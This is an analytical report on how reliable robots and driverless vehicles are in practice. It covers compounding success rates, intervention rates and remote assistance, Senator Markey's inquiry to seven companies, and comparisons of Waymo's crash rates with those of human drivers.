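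Figure's evidence for its dishwasher task is a video of one continuous four-minute run, in which the robot performs 61 actions with no human intervention. The robot closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The video shows that the robot can do the whole job, but Figure gives no success rate, and the video doesn't show how many attempts Figure needed to film it.

### The arithmetic of long jobs

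If each step of a job succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a job of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$p^{\,n}.$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step job about 82 per cent of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$) and a 61-step job, like Figure's, about 54 per cent of the time. To complete the 20-step job 99 per cent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.95 per cent of the time.

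In repetitive work, one failed move needn't spoil the next. Siemens and the British company Humanoid tested a two-armed, wheeled robot at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot picked up containers, carried them, and set them down for human workers. Instrumentation.co.za's *Bringing physical AI to the factory floor* (2026) reports 60 container moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime, and a success rate above 90 per cent.

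An eight-hour shift at that pace has 480 moves. At a 90 per cent success rate, 48 of them would fail, or one every ten minutes. The companies reported "above 90%", so the actual number would be lower. At 99.9 per cent, one move would fail about every two shifts.

| Success per step or move | 20-step job succeeds | 61-step job succeeds | Failures in 480 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.2% | 48 |
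| 99% | 82% | 54% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 0.48 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.05 |

Raising a success rate from 90 to 99.9 per cent means removing 99 of every 100 failures. If a method like Recap halved the failures in each round, this would take between six and seven rounds, and the later ones would probably be harder because the common mistakes would already be gone.

The formula for long jobs assumes that failures are independent, but often they aren't. A worn gripper may work perfectly on Monday and drop everything on Tuesday. When failures cluster, more whole jobs succeed than the formula predicts for the same average failure rate, but many more fail on the bad days. The formula also leaves out second attempts, which can change the result greatly.

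The companies in the Siemens trial didn't explain what they counted as a failure, or whether the robot or a worker dealt with it. According to Engadget's *Humanoid taps Bosch for humanoid robot production*, the wheeled model runs for four hours, so it would presumably need to be recharged or have its battery changed during an eight-hour shift.

Another measure is the share of time a robot works autonomously. A robot that Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics ran in a laundry reached 92 per cent, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If that refers to working time, people were involved for about 38 minutes of every eight hours. This could mean one long repair or more than 70 half-minute interruptions. Such frequent interruptions would require someone to be on hand all day, so the share of autonomous time can't replace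 the intervention rate, which is how often a person has to help.

### Failures that the machine notices and failures that it misses

A robot that drops a box and picks it up again has lost a few seconds. A robot that puts the wrong part in a kit and carries on may cause trouble weeks later in someone else's factory. Suppose a step fails with probability $q$, the robot notices a share $d$ of its failures, and it repairs a share $r$ of those it notices. The outcomes per step are then

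$$\underbrace{q\,d\,r}_{\text{repaired}} \qquad \underbrace{q\,d\,(1-r)}_{\text{needs help}} \qquad \underbrace{q\,(1-d)}_{\text{unnoticed}}$$

If $d$ and $r$ are both 0.9, the robot repairs about 39 of the 48 failures in the factory calculation, asks for help with about four, and misses about five. Better repair skills could eliminate the requests for help but wouldn't affect the five it misses. At a minute each, the repairs would take about 39 minutes of the shift.

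Robots can sometimes detect failure by touch. The fingertips of Figure's robots can sense a force of three grams, enough to detect that a pill has slipped out of their grip. When touch isn't enough, robots must rely on cameras, and judging a result from video is difficult. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, tested DeepMind's planner by having it sort videos of tasks in progress into five levels, from barely started to nearly finished. It chose the right level 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing, and some of its errors may have been only one level out. Still, a robot that cannot reliably tell whether it has finished may stop too early or keep tightening a bulb that is already tight.

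The planner did better at finding the moment when something important happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, scoring 91.3 per cent. Its average timing error was 0.96 seconds, or 48 millilitres of coffee if a jug pours 50 millilitres a second. Hansen and Xu also report progress in detecting spills and slips as they happen. These tests are relevant to $d$ but don't measure it directly, since a robot at work may fail in ways that the test videos don't include.

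Making a robot stop at weaker signs of trouble also causes more false alarms. If it wrongly stopped on 5 per cent of the 432 successful moves in the factory example, it would halt about 22 extra times a shift. Uber accepted slower emergency braking partly to avoid this kind of false alarm. A warehouse robot can tolerate more of them than a car at speed, because stopping in an aisle is usually harmless, but someone still has to restart the robot or it has to determine on its own that nothing is wrong.

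### Rare situations and the rest of the job

Unusual situations can be common as a group even when each one is rare. Suppose a packing job has 500 possible unusual situations, and each occurs once in 10,000 orders. About one order in 20 will contain at least one. If a company records 10,000 orders to train its robot, each situation has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing ($0.9999^{10000} \approx 0.37$), so about 184 of the 500 will be missing from the data. Recording 100,000 orders would capture almost all of them, but about ten examples of each might still not be enough for the robot to learn from.

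In a post published by Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that packs online orders blames the failure of earlier automation on a "long tail" of problems: variable workflows, different kinds of items, soft packaging and outside machinery. The company also reports that each new generation of models has brought a clear improvement at its customers' sites. A model that has learned from many other jobs may handle an unfamiliar parcel, whereas a programmed robot needs an engineer to write a rule for it.

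The problems that stop a robot are usually ordinary. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentions an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop, and a manufacturing part that landed in the wrong position. The company's partners use failures like these to choose what to demonstrate next, then retrain the model and test it again. This works well for failures that recur during testing, but helps less with one that first occurs overnight, months after installation.

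Some partners also had network problems, because the model ran on remote computers. Their robots therefore need a local fallback, as teleoperated robots do. DeepMind also offers a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, without a network connection.

Demonstrations tend to leave out the beginning and end of a job. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* explains that loading is hard because dishes are slippery, start in messy piles, and have to fit into racks with about a centimetre to spare. A person doing this chore also scrapes off the food, notices that the detergent has run out, takes a spoon out of the filter, and mops up the water. In a warehouse, the label printer jams, a bin that should hold six items holds five, and suction cups wear out. Dealing with these problems takes little of the day, but a robot that can't clear a jammed printer has to wait for someone to come, however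 well it packs.

A robot doesn't need to be able to fix every problem if it can recognise that a job is beyond it, put down whatever it is holding, and do something else. For example, a night-shift robot that sets aside three difficult orders for the morning leaves some work undone, but nobody has to rescue it. DeepMind has introduced a test that checks, among other things, whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask for help when unsure.

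### Who measured the success rates

Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and Figure all tested their own systems. The Siemens figures come from the robot's maker and a customer that also sells the software connecting the robot to the factory. Each company chose its own tasks and decided what counted as success. Newspapers and trade sites reported the numbers without running the tests themselves. The numbers may still be accurate, and DeepMind in particular published several poor results.

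Exame notes that the field has no widely accepted standard tests, which makes outside checks difficult. Comparing π0.7's 80 per cent for shirts with DeepMind's 40 per cent for ziplock bags doesn't show which model is better. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) marks some of its references to robot models as company blog posts with no peer-reviewed technical report.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) comes closer to an outside test. It compares general-purpose language models on a set of robot tasks called RoboColiseum. In its case studies, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot's base, torso and arms to throw away rubbish, take a cup from a cabinet, and open and go through a door. Extra guidance about handling objects improved its success. The evaluation also included a real robot. The case studies are qualitative, so they are better evidence of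 what the model can do than of how reliably it does it.

Independent testers would also need many more trials than a typical demonstration includes. A robot with a true success rate of only 86 per cent would still succeed in all 20 trials of a demonstration about one time in 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 moves in a row without a failure. At the pace of the Siemens trial, that takes 50 hours, and the result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Physical Intelligence advertises rapid updates as a benefit of its service, but each new version of the model may behave differently, so earlier trials become weaker evidence and the count has to start again.

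## How much physical work is done without a person, and who remains behind it?

Machines already do a great deal of physical work with nobody at the controls, nearly all of it in places that people have closed off or on tasks they have narrowed. The amount is hard to estimate because most published figures count machines sold rather than the work they do. A robot counts as one sale whether it is still in its crate, performing at a trade fair or moving boxes every night.

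### Mines, ports, factories and warehouses

Open-pit mines and container ports suit driverless vehicles well because the operator owns the roads and controls who can go near the machines. Driverless trucks haul ore from the digger to the crusher, and automated carriers move containers between the quay and the stacks. People still repair the trucks and fasten the containers on the ships. These sites show that very heavy vehicles can work without drivers, but much of that success depends on keeping people out of their way.

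The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts five million industrial robots operating in factories in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China.

Most of this is an older kind of automation. A welding robot in a fenced cell works without anyone at the controls, but it has few decisions to make because an engineer has programmed it and a clamp holds every part in the same position. If a part jams, the robot typically stops and a technician clears it. Of the five million robots, an unknown but probably small number use AI to decide what to do next.

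Warehouse robots appear in separate statistics on "service robots", broadly those that work outside manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales to businesses at almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,500 robots for transport and logistics. These robots mostly carry goods, and in many warehouses people still pick the items off the shelves and pack them.

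Some service robots are not meant to work alone. The federation's total includes telepresence robots, which let a distant person look and talk through a machine. The federation counts surgical robots separately, as medical robots, and a surgeon usually controls these throughout the operation.

The sales figures are also rough. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, which changes every year, and the International Federation of Robotics doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. The federation strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. For example, its *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) gives close to 20 million consumer robots sold in 2024, and the next report gives 34.2 million for 2025. The federation puts growth for that year at 37 per cent, but comparing the two reports would give about 70 per cent.

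### Farms

Suppliers covered by the 2025 report sold close to 19,500 agricultural robots in 2024, slightly fewer than the year before. Most of the decline was in cultivation and milking robots. A milking robot works in conditions nearly as controlled as a factory's. The cow walks into a stall, and an arm finds her teats and attaches the cups, so the farmer need not be in the barn. A machine that weeds a field has to cope with mud, slopes and plants that change every week, though it encounters fewer members of the public than a driverless taxi does.

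Guarding is a much smaller market. Search, rescue and security robots together reached only 3,100 sales in 2024.

### Driverless taxis and trucks

Driverless taxis are the largest test of full delegation among people who haven't agreed to take part. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the biggest fleet in the United States. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. The news site Semafor attributed the 20,000-car target to unnamed people.

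By 1 September, Waymo ran a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas. Bloomberg estimates that it had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The service areas of 12 of the cities total about 3,900 square kilometres. In October, Waymo added about 650 square kilometres across five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Even so, its cars serve only about 0.05 per cent of the land area of the United States.

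Inside those areas, the cars do a lot of work. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone. The cars had no passenger for nearly half their miles. Those miles are still evidence about autonomy, since the cars were driving themselves, but including them makes the useful work look almost twice as large as it is.

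Freight companies also run lorries without drivers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes remote staff in Texas and Pennsylvania who support driverless lorries day and night, but doesn't say how many lorries there are. Motorways are simpler to drive on than city streets because they normally have no pedestrians or side streets, but a loaded lorry needs much more room to stop than a car.

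### Humanoids, shipped and at work

The gap between the number of machines sold and the number put to work is especially wide for humanoids. The market research firm IDC estimates that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). It estimates that about 70 per cent went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres.

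The other 30 per cent, or about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from about 16 per cent, or roughly 3,000, in 2025. Most humanoids still go to labs and showrooms.

Other firms count differently. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites an estimate of about 19,100 for the same six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives the Chinese maker Unitree more than 7,000 shipments and 31 per cent of the market, which implies a total near 23,000. It is also unclear which company led in 2025. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, IDC put AgiBot first with about 5,200 robots, but Unitree then announced shipments of more than 5,500.

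Agility Robotics says its humanoid robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse in Georgia. At the pace of the Siemens trial, one robot could move that many in about ten weeks of continuous work. The company also reports that Digit moved about 25,000 totes at sites of the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98 per cent "operational accuracy". If that means the share of totes moved correctly, about 500 were moved incorrectly.

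At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months before Figure retired them. Sellers points out that each of these deployments covers one task in one controlled area. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoid robots in production in factories or supply chains through 2028.

Hexagon Robotics and Schaeffler have a more ambitious plan, which could grow to 1,000 robots. In an interview for *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), Hexagon Robotics president Arnaud Robert said he wants each robot to switch between jobs as demand moves around the factory, because a fixed machine is usually better for a single job in one place. He still doesn't expect a factory without people.

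### Homes

Vacuuming is probably the most common physical job that people delegate completely, measured by number of machines. Robots for chores such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns are by far the largest group of consumer robots. A robot vacuum can work unsupervised in an empty house because it is slow and light, its job is very narrow, and nobody is hurt if it gets stuck. Its owner still has to move cables out of its way and put the chairs back.

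A general household robot would have to handle glasses, hot pans and whatever a child has left on the stairs. The success of millions of robot vacuum cleaners is little evidence that a machine can do this alone.

### How Waymo's cars get help

Waymo describes its remote assistance in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in a letter to Senator Edward Markey. A car sends a request for advice when it encounters an ambiguous situation. Software passes the request to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The agent answers the question or suggests a path around an obstacle, while the car remains in control and can reject the advice. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then waits for a request from another car.

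Some requests only require an agent to check whether the cabin is clean. In others, the agent suggests a path for the car. In one example, the car delayed taking the suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo told Markey that its cars sometimes send requests when they could confidently proceed without help, and that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.

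In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week. About half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines, through outside contractors. The rest work in Arizona and Michigan, including a specialist team that deals with collisions, the police and tow trucks.

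Having one person help 43 cars is very different from having someone secretly drive each car from an office. Waymo also says a car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If that works reliably, the driving is fully delegated, and the agents mostly help the car complete its trip.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies asking about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, compares their answers. In the table, delay is the time in milliseconds that a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote assistant.

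| Company | Where assistants work | Can they move the vehicle directly? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Only a 2 mph tool for clearing a traffic lane | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
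| Zoox | United States | No | Worst case 333 |

Tesla described direct control as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, for instance to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo's tool makes a stopped car creep forward at a fixed steering angle, and Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the differences in delay as a serious safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The concern seems overstated when the remote agent only gives advice. The agent already takes seconds to answer, so another tenth of a second matters little if the car does check the road before acting.

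Delay matters much more when a person controls the movement. A car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, and it travels further while the operator reacts. Of the seven companies, Tesla allows the most direct control, but it gave no figure for delay. It said that its system checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands.

Waymo was also the only company with a substantial share of assistants who don't hold a US driving licence. Those in the Philippines need a local licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Markey's office considers this inadequate. Waymo's certification for each type of request may be a better guide to whether an assistant can do the job than a licence, which shows that someone has passed a test on the rules. Error rates for assistants with and without US licences would help settle the question, but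 Waymo hasn't published them.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Waymo and May Mobility called the number confidential, and May Mobility added that figures from different companies weren't comparable. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies".

Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. That suggests its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

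### Advice that a car should have refused

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. Markey's office contrasts this assurance with an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. According to the office, the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

A car can fairly easily reject a suggested path that runs into a cyclist, because its sensors detect the cyclist, but a wrong answer about whether a bus is loading children is harder to reject. The lane beside the bus may be clear at that moment, so the path passes a collision check. The car also requests help when its confidence in its own interpretation is lowest, which leaves it little basis for rejecting the answer.

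The incident shows that an assistant who never touches the steering can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre, but one case can't show how often this happens. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence contributed, but offers no evidence that either did.

### When help means moving the robot's hands

Remote assistance works for cars partly because a useful answer can be very short. A taxi told to "go around on the left" can already steer itself. A robot that can't get a lid onto a jar often has the right instructions but can't carry them out with its fingers. Advice may not be enough, and a person may have to take control of the arms.

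The International Federation of Robotics notes that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and "often require human teleoperation". As long as a humanoid needs teleoperation, it occupies one person, so the ratio of one agent to 43 cars doesn't apply. A person still does the work, but from another room or another country.

A stranger who loads a household's dishwasher by teleoperating a robot also sees the kitchen and anyone who walks in, so the household has in effect hired a remote domestic worker. Delay is a practical problem too, because a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, which is enough to knock over a glass.

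Other people control robots to record training demonstrations. The government data-collection centres in IDC's estimates do this work, and CGTN lists data collection as the third-largest use of humanoids shipped in 2025, after entertainment and after research and education. A humanoid in such a centre may fold shirts all day, but a person controls every movement, so this doesn't count as paid work done without a person.

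Shipment statistics don't count the people behind the robots' work, so a rise in humanoid sales can come with a rise in human labour that the figures don't show. Hexagon tries to collect training data while its robots do real jobs.

### Hours, pay and the crews on the ground

The letters to Markey describe remote assistants' working conditions in unusual detail, though only from the employers' side. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours a day actively working, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, and work at most five days in a row.

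Employers monitor the work closely. May Mobility records its assistants' screens and keeps their phones out of reach. Waymo measures how accurately and quickly its agents handle requests, and agents who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain. Every three months, 45 per cent of its agents take a random drug and alcohol test. Waymo also assesses agents' mental health and cognitive overload, and lets tired agents log out for a break.

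Waymo's agents avoid one of the problems Bainbridge described, because they don't have to watch an uneventful drive for hours. But they have another, because they join each scene in the middle, without having seen the last few streets, and must understand it within seconds. Measuring how quickly agents respond may add to the pressure to answer before they understand the scene.

Markey's 14 questions didn't cover pay, and none of the companies disclosed a wage. Aurora said its assistants can receive bonuses and company shares. Waymo's letter doesn't describe what its contractors in the Philippines pay or offer their workers.

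Many more people work near the vehicles. Waymo lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, staff who get cars ready for passengers, security guards, and professional drivers who test the technology. It says these roles account for hundreds of jobs across its cities, many of them through partner companies, but doesn't report pay or hours. Motional sends a field crew when it can't solve a problem remotely.

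Between fares, a taxi driver does chores such as wiping the seats, refuelling and noticing a flat tyre. Without a driver, these chores become separate jobs. Better software should reduce the number of questions to remote assistants, but passengers will still leave a mess, so the need for cleaners will grow with the number of rides.

### Why the intervention rate matters more than the empty seat

An empty driver's seat shows only that nobody is driving from that seat. A taxi that needs a person's advice every ten miles looks the same from the pavement as one that needs it every ten thousand, so telling them apart requires the intervention rate, meaning how often a person has to help.

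The number of assistants isn't enough to work out how often Waymo's cars get help. Each week in early 2026, the company's 70 assistant posts provided 11,760 hours of work and its cars drove about four million miles. Even if we assume each request takes half a minute, the miles between answered requests depend on how busy the assistants are, which Waymo hasn't disclosed.

| Share of agents' time spent on requests | Miles per answered request |
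|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 280 |

All three rows are compatible with one agent for every 43 cars, but they describe very different machines. These machines would also behave differently in an emergency that made many cars request help at once.

The number of help requests per mile also determines how many people a larger fleet will need. If Waymo had 20,000 cars, each driving as much and needing help as often as its cars do now, it would need about 470 agents on duty. If requests per mile fell to a tenth of that level, about 47 would be enough. Waymo says its rate has fallen materially but gives no figures.

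Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its system, since the cars resolve most of them alone. The objection is fair, because a raw count gives a question about a dirty seat the same weight as one about a school bus. A company could also improve its score by making its cars ask less often, and a car that never noticed it was in trouble would have the lowest count.

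Besides a raw count, Markey had asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would leave out cabin checks and questions that cars resolve without help. An even better measure would separate cases in which the vehicle could have continued alone from those in which it would have stayed stuck, and would report wrong answers from both the vehicle and the human assistant.

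Factory customers can find out more easily, since they can watch the robot and count how often a person steps in. Hexagon treats human intervention and cycle time, the time a robot takes to complete one round of its task, as its two most important measures. A robot that places parts quickly but needs a worker's help every ten minutes would do well on cycle time but badly on human intervention.

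## Are driverless vehicles safer than the drivers they replace?

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often per mile than the average human driver on ordinary streets in the same cities. The evidence is good for injuries but thinner for deaths, and there is almost none for other companies. The comparison is possible because Waymo publishes its mileage and because an NHTSA rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving.

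### Two estimates for the same fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas the company analyses. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with its estimate of the number average drivers would have had over the same distance. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, both of which Waymo publishes.

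| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent, even if we treat the human figure as exact. Waymo relies on police reports to classify severity and marks it as unknown if a report hasn't arrived, so one or two late reports could change the count noticeably.

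Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It limits the data to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the 32 per cent that NHTSA estimates drivers never report, which multiplies the human count by $1/0.68 \approx 1.47$. Without this correction, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

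In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did a separate analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They used Waymo's mileage but decided for themselves which crashes to count. In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they found 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

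| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result provides almost no evidence of how well the cars drive there. Waymo had two crashes over a distance in which average human drivers would have had 1.9, and two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo's later figures, which cover 21 million miles in Austin, show an 84 per cent reduction in injury crashes.

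Pooling the four areas makes little difference to the comparison, even though Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and the human miles were spread differently. If human drivers had split their miles between the areas as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes, so Waymo's 64 would still be 67 per cent fewer.

For injury crashes, the two analyses give almost the same overall reduction, 82 and 81 per cent, but their estimates of the human injury rate differ widely. In San Francisco, the human rate is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, who averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's own San Francisco rate is also higher in its analysis than in the IIHS study, at 0.67 against 0.31, partly because Waymo counts every alleged injury. Comparing a Waymo rate from one analysis with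 a human rate from the other would therefore be a mistake.

### What counts as a crash

Until it changed in 2025, the Standing General Order required companies to report even trivial contact, while people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues began with 372 reports of crashes involving Waymo cars with no one at the wheel. Counting all of them would give 7.4 crashes per million miles and make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

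Instead, they read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They counted the 25 crashes for which they answered "yes" and the 39 for which they answered "maybe", and rejected the other 308 reports. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 139 of the rejected reports belonged in the count. Across all companies, 16 per cent of the rejected reports mentioned police involvement. Adding that share of Waymo's rejected reports to the count would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million, still 44 per cent below the human rate.

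A more awkward problem is that the operators write the descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify these texts and checked the results against the coded fields in each report. In 26 crashes, the coded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. The model's classification matched in only seven of them, and Jang thinks the operators' framing influenced it. In 18 of the 241 crashes with a coded injury, the description omitted the injury, which led the model to classify the crash as too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues could see the coded fields as well as the descriptions, which should limit this problem in their study, but companies had redacted parts of nearly every description.

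Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on these texts. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a claims study covering 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles. The study found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88 and 92 per cent compared with human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent of the company.

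### Who the human drivers are

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Including them makes sense when estimating how many crashes Waymo would prevent by replacing the current mix of driving. But many Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi, and a working taxi driver may be safer than average. Waymo says nobody publishes the data needed for a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

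If professional drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, the 68 per cent advantage in the IIHS study would shrink to about 37 per cent. This assumption is only illustrative, but it shows how much the safety advantage depends on which driver the vehicle replaces.

Neither analysis covers freeways. Waymo did not run driverless cars on them during the IIHS study period, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles since then for a comparison. About 22 per cent of police-reported human crash involvements in the study areas happened on freeways. Leaving those crashes out of the human figures makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't show how safely Waymo's cars drive at freeway speeds.

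### Cars with nobody inside

A car with no driver or passenger has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. About 81 per cent of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes involving occupied cars.

Jang's study of crash reports measured the same effect across companies. Injuries occurred in 28 per cent of 167 driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of crashes with human drivers. Among the 80 driverless crashes with a passenger on board, 44 per cent involved injuries. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

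The IIHS figures allow a rough correction of the injury rate for empty cars. If crashes with an unknown injury outcome are counted as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's rate was about 75 per cent below the human rate. If crashes of empty cars had produced injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, the reduction would have been about 66 per cent, so most of the advantage remains. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

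Driverless taxis also add traffic because they drive empty to collect passengers. At the IIHS rates, driverless cars would have to drive more than three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of crashes rose. The comparison is less favourable when they replace bus rides or walks.

### Which crashes become rarer

Most companies don't publish their mileage, but researchers can still compare their mix of crashes with that of human drivers. Jang did this for all companies that reported to NHTSA, using national police data for human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at only 23 to 46 per cent of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, the figure was 19 to 56 per cent. The ranges cover different ways of deciding which crashes to include.

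A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate, since other kinds of crash could have increased. But Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 it expected from human drivers over the same mileage, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72. Jang's paper is a preprint by one author, and the language model's coding of turning crashes can't be checked directly, but the agreement with Waymo's rates makes both findings more believable.

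Rear-end crashes have fallen less. Waymo had 88 with injuries, about half of the 169 it expected. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, Jang found that automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. An automated car can do little about a driver behind it who isn't looking, though it may make these crashes more likely if it brakes unexpectedly.

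Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. It judged that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, often stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

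In the most dramatic case, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car wasn't approved for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV tried to go around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

Nothing hit the Waymo, so this crash is left out of Waymo's comparison, which counts only crashes involving contact with its vehicle. The human benchmark has the same rule, because police data don't normally count vehicles that made no contact. But the rule may understate the risk from a fleet whose typical mistake is stopping where other people have to swerve.

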